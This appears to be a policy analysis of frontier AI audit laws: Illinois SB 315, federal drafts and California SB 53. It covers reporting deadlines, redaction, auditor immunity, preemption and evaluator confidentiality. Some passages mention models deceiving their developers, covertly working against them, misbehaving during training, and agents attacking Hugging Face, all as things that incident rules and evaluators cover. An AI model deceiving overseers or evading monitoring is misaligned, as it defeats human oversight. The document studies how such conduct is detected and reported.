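| Government's copy of the audit | Redacted | Full | None |
| Recipient's duty | None specific to audit reports | Review them and refer violations | None, as there are no audit reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation |

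### Who files, and how often

In Illinois, the auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Under the federal draft, the auditor would file the report directly with the director of CAISI, now CAISSI. Within 30 days of the audit's end, the developer would file its own account of the main findings and its response to them, along with the auditor's signed opinion on whether the response was enough.

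Direct filing is the better design, because the developer cannot delay or soften bad news and the director can compare the auditor's account with the developer's. Its main drawback is that a factual mistake could reach the government before the developer can correct it. An auditor can reduce that risk by showing the developer a draft first.

A law must also settle how often audits take place. If a developer releases a model every three months, a yearly audit might not examine a model until three newer ones are out. With audits every six months, that number would fall to one. The federal draft would also have required auditors to verify compliance continuously and let the director order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings or follow up a serious incident. One clause mentions audits more often than every 12 months while others set a six-month cycle, so the draft still needed editing.

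Neither text sets a deadline for auditors to finish. Illinois requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028, so a company could hire one that December and receive the report well into 2029. CAISI could have set a deadline by rule, but it would have had little time to use the system because the draft's sections on CAISI and on developers' transparency would have expired three years after enactment. With the first audit due within a year, each developer would have gone through about five rounds at most.

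### What triggers an urgent report

Illinois requires urgent reports only from developers, and only about critical safety incidents. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

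A thief could therefore copy a model's weights without triggering an urgent report in Illinois, as long as nobody was hurt. The federal draft would have covered any unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control or failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, but it would have given developers 15 days to report. Because a thief can copy stolen weights again within hours, the best rule for such thefts would combine the broad federal definition with the short Illinois deadline.

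Only the federal draft requires auditors to report anything urgently. An auditor would have had seven days to tell CAISI after determining that one of its earlier conclusions no longer held, for example that a model conformed to the developer's published framework. The developer would then have had seven days to respond, again with the auditor's signed opinion attached. But because the rule covers only changes to earlier conclusions, a serious danger found in an auditor's first audit of a developer could have waited for the ordinary report.

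An Illinois auditor has no duty to report anything urgently. The state must provide a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, but an auditor under a confidentiality agreement may not feel free to use it. The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, but do not mention outside auditors.

### What the report contains

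The Illinois report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

None of this requires the auditor to judge whether the developer's safety rules are any good. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run one short test of whether a model can help make biological weapons. If the developer runs the test, it has kept its promise, even if a competent tester would consider the test far too easy.

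The federal draft would also have asked auditors to judge adequacy, against a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets the standard if it has reduced a model's risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $50 billion. The average loss is $500 million a year. If the model is expected to bring $2 billion a year in benefits, it passes, although many people would find that chance of disaster alarming. The auditor would also have to estimate both the risk and the benefits, and there is no settled method for either. It is right to ask auditors about adequacy, but this standard would allow more risk from a model with larger expected benefits.

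The draft has stronger disclosure rules than Illinois. It would have required auditors to describe any limits on their access and certify that they had left out nothing material. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes, but it does not explicitly require the report to disclose these restrictions.

Neither Illinois nor the federal draft requires enough detail in an audit report for a government laboratory to repeat a test. Illinois requires the audit's methodology, and the federal draft its scope, methods and materials, but neither requires model versions, time limits or results for each task. Under the federal draft, CAISI could have added these by rule, but Illinois gives its agency no express power to do so.

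### Who receives copies

The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to automatically send both state offices a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer must also give them access to the report on request, again "with redactions". This resolves most of the disagreement among law firms about whether Illinois receives the full report automatically, a redacted version, or access only on request.

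One clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public-records requests. Legislators evidently expected the state to hold a full report sometimes, perhaps after a lawsuit or because a developer offered one. But the audit section does not require developers to provide one, so the state and the public normally receive the same version.

Under the federal draft, CAISI would have received the auditor's report directly, and the reporting clause gives the developer no chance to redact it first. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive reports too. The public would have received periodic, redacted summaries of findings across audits. Officials would have had much more to act on than they do under Illinois's approach, which gives outside researchers something to check. A law could do both by sending the government the full report and publishing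 a redacted one.

### What the recipient must do, and with what money

Illinois officials must review the critical safety incident reports that developers send them, but the Act doesn't require them to review audit reports. They could leave an audit report unread, even one that found serious problems, without violating the Act. From 2029 the agency must send the Governor and legislature a yearly report on incidents, and it may include other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

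The agency does have a way to pay for reviewers, because it must charge each large developer a proportionate share of the cost of administering the Act. If that cost were $3 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $500,000.

Under the draft, CAISI would have reviewed audits, referred violations to the US Attorney General or another agency, recommended new laws, published combined findings and disciplined auditors. The draft set no deadline for any of these steps, so a referral could have come months after the audit report.

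The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described this as an appropriation, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. The sponsors put CAISI's existing appropriation at $15 million in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), so full funding would have been nearly seven times as much. CAISI could also have charged fees to auditors and large developers.

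A confidentiality clause might have weakened the referrals. When a company or evaluator gave CAISI information under CAISI's listed duties, which included reviewing audits, the clause would have barred any government from using it to regulate that organisation's activities. A court might have applied the clause only to information that companies volunteered. On a broader reading, prosecutors could have used the auditor's report against a developer but not the developer's own admissions in its response. Anyone reviving the draft should fix this.

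### What happens if a developer does not comply

An Illinois developer that fails to commission an audit, send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The first fine is small enough that, at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a developer could save as much by skipping a deeper audit. Bad publicity would probably cost it more than the fine.

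The federal draft's transparency section set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counted each day as a separate violation. A developer that ignored a duty for 90 days could have owed $90 million. Courts would often have imposed less, but the fine would have kept growing until the company complied.

The texts differ even more on how to deal with bad auditors. Illinois sets no penalty for careless audit work. The federal draft would have required CAISI to revoke an auditor's licence in several circumstances, including when models the auditor had verified turned out not to meet the risk standard.

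A government also needs a way to notice when a report is missing. In Illinois, from January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the agency, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Staff can compare that list with the audit reports they receive to see which are missing.

### A skipped test, found in March

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. In September 2028, the company releases a model without running the test. An auditor misses the omission that autumn and reports that the model conforms to the framework. On 10 March 2029, during the next audit, the same auditor discovers that the test was never run. It finishes the audit and delivers its report on 30 April.

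The table compares what would happen in Illinois, under the June draft if Congress had enacted it, and in California if the developer had hired the auditor voluntarily.

| Date in 2029 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The auditor has no duty to tell the state | The auditor determines that its earlier finding was wrong | The auditor has no duty to tell the state |
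| 17 March | Nothing due | CAISI and participating state attorneys general should have the auditor's urgent report | Nothing due |
| 24 March | Nothing due | CAISI should have the developer's response and the auditor's opinion of it | Nothing due |
| 7 April | Nothing due | The developer must tell the auditor what it has done | Nothing due |
| 30 April | The developer receives the report | CAISI receives the full report | The developer receives the report |
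| 30 May | The agency, the Attorney General and the public should have the redacted report | CAISI should have the developer's post-audit report | Nothing due |

CAISI would learn of the omission within a week, and Illinois within 81 days, but both could take longer. The federal one-week period begins when the auditor "determines" that its earlier finding was wrong, which could be some time after it first suspects an error. In Illinois, a slower auditor would delay the start of the developer's 30 days.

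If the developer had released the model after the autumn audit, the auditor would have had no earlier finding about it to correct. CAISI might then have learned of the omission only from the full report on 30 April, 51 days after the discovery. Under the draft, CAISI would hear much sooner about an omission that made an old report wrong than about the same omission with a new model, which is hard to justify.

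The 72-hour rule would not help Illinois, because the skipped test has hurt nobody and involves no deception by the model, so it is not a critical safety incident. The developer could redact details of the biological test on public-safety grounds, but it would have to describe and justify the redaction. Once the Attorney General has the report, skipping the test is probably enough for a penalty, because the developer broke its own framework.

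California might never find out that the company had failed to test every model, because no outsider would have checked without a voluntary audit. An employee might come forward, since SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report violations to the Attorney General. The law also forbids a developer to make false statements about following its framework, so the company would commit a second violation if it kept claiming to test every model. Someone would still have to discover that it hadn't.

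### The July bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the VET AI Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes large changes from June. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would replace CAISI as the main recipient of reports and the licensing authority for auditors. The bill also separates checking compliance from judging safety. Large developers, which must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. Only very large developers, which spend at least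 $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion, would also need a licensed auditor to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

The bill's approach to compliance audits is closer to Illinois's. The audits would happen once a year instead of twice, and the developer's redacted report would go to the public, the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who had opted in.

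It goes well beyond both earlier texts on the worst dangers. A licensed auditor that judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. In the example of the skipped test, the 72-hour rule would apply only if the auditor had evidence that the model was dangerous. Otherwise, the auditor could leave the omission for the yearly report.

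### Should auditors be immune from lawsuits?

Under the June draft, licensed auditors would have been immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The best argument for this immunity is that an auditor could owe far more than it would earn from most audits. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and an auditor held 2% responsible for a $1 billion loss would owe $20 million. Insurers might refuse to cover that risk, and small non-profits might leave a field that already has too few testers.

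The argument against immunity is that it protects careless auditors as well as unlucky ones. A rule like the draft's would have barred patients' negligence claim against the certifier of PIP's breast implants. Auditors who know they cannot be sued also have less reason to spend extra time on difficult tests.

American courts already limit some negligence claims against auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit but was not their client. Courts are more willing to allow claims over physical injury, which are the hardest to dismiss as a business risk. Immunity for auditors would therefore matter most to people who had been physically injured.

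Those people could still have sued the developer, because the draft preserved product-liability claims. That makes auditor immunity much less harmful than the developer immunity that California considered and dropped. But a developer might not survive a catastrophe, and the auditor could then be one of the few defendants left.

Complete immunity goes further than the shortage of auditors justifies. Congress could cap an auditor's liability at a multiple of its fee, with no cap for reckless or dishonest work. It could separately protect auditors who report a danger to the government in good faith, as it did for financial auditors in 1995. The sponsors may have reconsidered immunity, since their July summary does not mention it and describes a ban on material misrepresentations in auditors' reports.

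### Should federal law override state law?

Both federal texts would displace state rules. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, while leaving in place laws on how people use AI. The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors name SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act as the kind of law they mean. If the bill passed before 2028, Illinois might never receive an audit report.

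Supporters want to spare companies from conflicting rules. Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Opposition came from both parties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a statement calling it "a giveaway to the AI industry" and reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, told reporters that federal preemption was a "non-starter".

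The patchwork argument is weak for audits at present, because the three states with frontier AI safety laws all used a similar template and only Illinois requires an audit. The argument would become stronger if other states adopted different audit rules. If one round of thorough company audits occupies 30 people for a year, five states that each required a separate round would need 150 people, a large part of the private workforce in this field, and much of their work would be repetition.

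Congress could avoid the repetition without overriding state laws. Illinois already lets a developer comply with its Act by following a federal law that the agency has designated as equivalent. The federal law must require independent audits and incident reports that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The June draft would probably have met this standard for audits, since it required more of them and required them to answer harder questions. It is less clear whether the draft would have met the standard for incident reports, because it covered more kinds of incident but gave developers 15 days to report them, while Illinois gives 72 hours.

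An override could also leave a gap between state and federal audits. The June draft gave developers a year before their first federal audit. If it had been enacted in, say, December 2027 and its ban on state rules had taken effect immediately, it would have cancelled the Illinois audits due in 2028 and put nothing in their place until December 2028. Congress could prevent such a gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

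### State attorneys general as a second recipient

The June draft would have softened the override by letting state attorneys general opt in to enforcement. Those who did would have received the auditors' reports and could have sued developers. The sponsors' *Frequently Asked Questions* argues that this arrangement keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

There is a good argument for sending audit reports directly to states as well, because the federal recipient would sit inside an administration that may not want to act against a favoured company. CAISI's staff reportedly have an informal line to the White House, which makes that worry more concrete. A state that already has the report doesn't have to wait for a federal referral.

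The protection has limits. State officials would have had to notify the US Attorney General before suing, or when suing if earlier notice was not feasible, and they could not have started a case over violations that a federal case already covered. If the federal government sued later, the state's case would have stopped only for the violations both cases covered, and the pause would have ended if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding the merits. That is narrower than the Washington Examiner's claim that the federal government could "immediately freeze and override" any state lawsuit. But a federal administration could still have brought a weak case, settled it cheaply and perhaps left the state with nothing to pursue.

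More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. An audit report may describe how a model helps with a weapon or where a company's security is poor. The real figures are unknown, but if 50 offices each had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. States could instead read full reports on a secure federal system and download only the findings that concern possible violations. That would preserve most of the benefit, provided that the federal government could not cut off their access.

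### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

The June draft and the Illinois Act both rely on disclosure and fines. The draft would not have required government approval before a model's release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a stricter system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

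Such a plan would make the timing of reports far more important. An 81-day delay, as in the Illinois example, would outlast a 60-day wait and take up most of a 90-day one. Officials would need evaluators to report directly to them within days, with enough detail to support a decision to block training if it were challenged in court. A yearly redacted report would be almost useless for that purpose.

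David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping regulation to their own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading developer asks for rules on the whole industry, because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than new rivals can. If a government can block training, companies could also lobby it to block a competitor's training.

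The strength of the objection depends on how the law is designed. The Illinois audit duty starts at $500 million in revenue, and the July bill's at $1 billion in AI spending, so neither would burden an ordinary start-up. Neither lets a developer delay a competitor's release. Capture is a more serious worry where companies choose their auditors and edit the reports before officials see them, as Illinois allows. It would be harder if auditors filed their reports directly, the government received full copies, and there were a second recipient in the states. These requirements would constrain Anthropic as much as its rivals.

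## Who may see the findings, and who may withhold them?

Laws can require auditors to file reports with government, but most outside evaluators of frontier models work under contracts with the developers. A developer can use the contract to keep findings from officials as well as the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A House of Commons committee then asked for the full text.

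Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026, writing that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that its absence made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a case for not publishing information did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

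### Three reasons for secrecy

Byrne's distinction is sound, because most secrets need protection only from certain people and for a certain time.

| Reason | Typical material | Who should not see it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Computing budgets, training methods, internal productivity figures | Competitors, and therefore the public | Until the information no longer helps a rival |
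| Security of the model | Gaps in monitoring, how the company guards its weights | Anyone who is not fixing or checking the weakness | Until the developer has fixed it |
| Help to attackers | Working exploits, prompts that defeat safeguards, steps towards a weapon | Almost everyone, including most officials | Often indefinitely |

Trade secrets are the weakest reason for keeping a report from government, since a government measurement institute does not sell models. The company is really worried about a leak, or about an administration that favours a rival. Secrecy about a security flaw should end soon after the flaw is fixed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. Google's Project Zero is a precedent from software security. Its researchers normally give a company 90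 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

Instructions for an attack can stay dangerous for years, but the attack's success rate doesn't tell anyone how to carry it out. None of the three reasons for withholding findings justifies hiding who ran a test, what they concluded or that someone edited the report.

### One report in three versions

Brundage and colleagues' proposal for full and redacted texts leaves open what goes into each. In the invented case of the model that broke into 17% of simulated networks, a measurement institute could divide the report like this:

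| Part of the report | Receiving body | Other agencies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, success rate and uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version, time limit, number of runs | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the model is on sale |
| Kind of flaw the model exploited | Yes | Yes, for agencies that defend networks | After companies have had time to fix it |
| The networks and full transcripts | Yes | Only if an agency needs them | No |
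| The developer's training methods | Where the conclusion depends on them | No | No |
| List of redactions, with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developer should be able to propose redactions, but the receiving body should decide on them. Illinois instead lets the developer redact even the state's copy.

An edited report can mislead without containing a false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

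In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR, which had read the private version of the report, thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A public body that had only the public version would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

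Outside readers also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it. METR said that for the review it had seen five passages that Anthropic left out of the public text.

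### What evaluators inside the laboratories have agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

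| Arrangement | Work | Who can redact | Who can delay publication | May the evaluator go to government without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Anthropic, for non-public information | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, by request | Unclear |
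| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, by request | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks | OpenAI, for non-public information | OpenAI, by request | Published terms are silent |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, by request | Unclear |

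Anthropic's "narrow" redactions to METR's November assessment removed most of the best evidence, although METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". They help readers judge how much to trust a conclusion, but they don't let anyone check it.

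OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot with Transluce much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI declined.

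Two of the terms could keep important findings from the public. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question the company's managers but is not a public body. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but exempts deception that appears in a test designed to elicit it. If Transluce designed such a test and an internal model deceived its overseers, OpenAI might have no duty to tell the state.

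The other term, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the system's logs to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm the remark, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects the company from having employees' mistaken remarks published, but it also makes it harder for an insider to get bad news out.

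Goodfire's arrangement is less like an audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. A body receiving the findings would have little reason to treat them as independent assurance.

### Can an evaluator tell the government?

Even with a promise to publish, an evaluator may not be able to take an urgent finding to officials first. METR partners with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, according to its website, but these relationships do not necessarily allow it to share a developer's secrets with either.

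*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from OpenAI's earlier contracts with testers, which suggest how the rule might work. Under one, the tester's own work product and the contract terms were confidential, and the tester could not disclose them to others. Another allowed disclosures "required by law or court order", provided that the tester tried to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

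If the 2026 agreements have similar clauses, an evaluator could not volunteer a finding to a government body, but it could report one if a statute required it to. A duty to report would therefore achieve much more than an optional channel like the one in Illinois.

American law gives evaluators only limited protection when they report findings to the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields individuals from trade-secret liability if they tell an official in confidence about a suspected violation of law, but it may not cover someone who reports only that a model has a dangerous ability.

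Legislators could copy the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from telling the SEC about possible securities violations. An AI version would have to cover reports of listed dangers as well as violations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts of the dismissals.

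OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the three had shared.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

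The public record does not establish whether they broke a reasonable rule, but it shows that an employee whose job included talking to an evaluator could lose that job in a dispute over how he did it. Whichever account is right, other employees may now give evaluators shorter answers.

SB 53 gives safety employees limited protection when they speak to outside evaluators, because its whistleblower provisions do not list evaluators among the people who can receive their concerns. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they may share. Legislators could go further by protecting employees who answer an approved auditor's questions in good faith.

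### How a public body can protect what it holds

Developers will resist giving officials the full text if a journalist or competitor can get it with a public-records request. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outside government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that "confidential" covers commercial information that a company normally keeps private and gives to an agency under an assurance of privacy. A company no longer has to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm.

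This exemption may not cover results from the government's own tests, because the agency did not obtain them from anyone. To withhold an attack method that government staff discovered, the agency might need to classify it or rely on a separate statute. A narrow statute that protects exploits and training methods but leaves the conclusions open to request would be better than one that exempts entire audit reports. In Britain, an authority that relies on the exemption for commercial interests must also weigh those interests against the public interest in disclosure.

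Legal exemptions don't stop leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a restrictive agreement. Officials could do the same, or read the report in a government room on computers with no outside connection.

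Keeping findings in secure rooms has a drawback, because staff can't act on what they have never seen. The officials who decide on referrals need the conclusion and the reason it matters, even if only two specialists may read the exploit. Reading findings on the developer's premises is also a poor substitute for holding a copy, since the developer could end access during a dispute.

Limits on enforcement are a third form of protection. If a company volunteers certain security information in good faith, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 bars US agencies from using it directly as evidence in a civil case without the company's consent. Agencies can still use the same facts if they obtain them independently.

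Without that second part, a developer could volunteer its most damaging documents and put them beyond the reach of any prosecutor. A law on AI reports could protect what a developer volunteers while still letting enforcers demand the underlying records. It should not protect documents that the developer was required to file.

### Does confidentiality produce candour or concealment?

The two versions of Anthropic's August report give some support to both claims. The company was more open about its uncertainty in the version that fewer people could read. The public version had a more reassuring sentence, and the public learned about the difference because an evaluator had the right to discuss it.

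In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and hazards since 1976. It removes names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. People have filed more than two million reports, many of them about errors that nobody else would have recorded. This is good evidence that confidentiality can bring out information, but only where reporting is voluntary. Removing names would also hide a frontier developer less well than a pilot, because there are only six such developers and hundreds of thousands of pilots.

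An agency can also withhold results without any request from industry, as NASA did. In the early 2000s, it surveyed more than 20,000 pilots about safety problems. In 2007, it refused to give the Associated Press the data, partly on the grounds that the results could damage public confidence in airlines and their commercial welfare. It released an edited version that December, after a congressional hearing.

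Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners' findings are secret by law, partly because a bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money and destroy a bank that might have recovered. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and the public had not seen them. The main failure was that the Federal Reserve knew about the problems and acted too slowly, but secrecy meant that nobody outside could press it to move faster.

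The argument for hiding conclusions is weaker in AI than in banking, because an AI developer faces nothing quite like a bank run. Customers might leave after a bad report, but that is a normal consequence of selling a risky product.

Confidentiality is easier to defend for raw evidence, though it has a drawback there too. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgements, because the science of losing control of AI is still immature. For example, much of the evidence redacted from METR's November assessment had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. If officials have the full text, at least one more group can interpret that evidence.

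Officials have their own reasons to hide bad results. They may want to promote a domestic industry or avoid admitting that they missed a danger. The halt to CAISI's publications makes this concern more pressing. Developers can be candid with officials without officials having complete discretion over what the public learns.

### Making a finding hard to bury

A fixed publication date reduces that discretion. For example, if a report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to propose redactions, and the receiving body would have to publish a summary by 15 April. A named official could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but would have to state publicly which of the three reasons for secrecy applied. If the body missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish the summary. If the developer released a new model every three months, a 45-day deadline would usually mean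 that the summary came out while the tested model was still the latest.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a stricter timetable in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had to approve any disclosure of non-public facts. They received the draft one week before publication but could not use that time to block the report.

Suppressing a report quietly is riskier when a second body also receives it. An inspector general, a legislative committee or a state attorney general could receive the full report on the same day as the main recipient. If each recipient had a 30% chance of staying silent about a bad result, and they decided independently, the chance of both staying silent would be 9%. If both answered to the same minister, it could be close to 30%. In Britain, Byrne's committee would be a useful second recipient because its members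 include opposition politicians. For results from classified tests, such as the US ones, the second recipient would also need security clearance.

A public log of the reports received would let outsiders notice when a summary is missing. Each entry could give the evaluator, the developer, the general subject, the date of receipt and the date when the summary is due. If a model's existence is secret, the body could use a codename and replace it when the model is released. If the log listed 24 reports whose summaries were due and the body had published only 20, anyone could ask about the other four.

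The log should record each evaluation when it begins, because some evaluations never produce a report. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw without any public notice. If a developer withdraws after seeing a bad draft, the published results will look better than the full set.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured this effect in medicine by comparing the US drug regulator's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. Turner's team could count the missing trials only because the companies had registered them with the regulator before anyone knew the results.

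## What can the United States body do with reports now?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, can read any report an outside tester sends, and its staff have the skills to judge one. It cannot demand a report, make a developer respond to one or stop a release. Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre, so the department could close it about as easily as it renamed it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, concluded that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to the centre's staff.

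CAISI has no statute, only a list of tasks on NIST's website. Most would suit a body that receives reports, such as developing test methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The exception is representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments. Officials who argue abroad that safety rules are excessive may find it awkward to publish evidence that an American model is dangerous.

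### What developers have agreed to

The centre gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in 2024. Those agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

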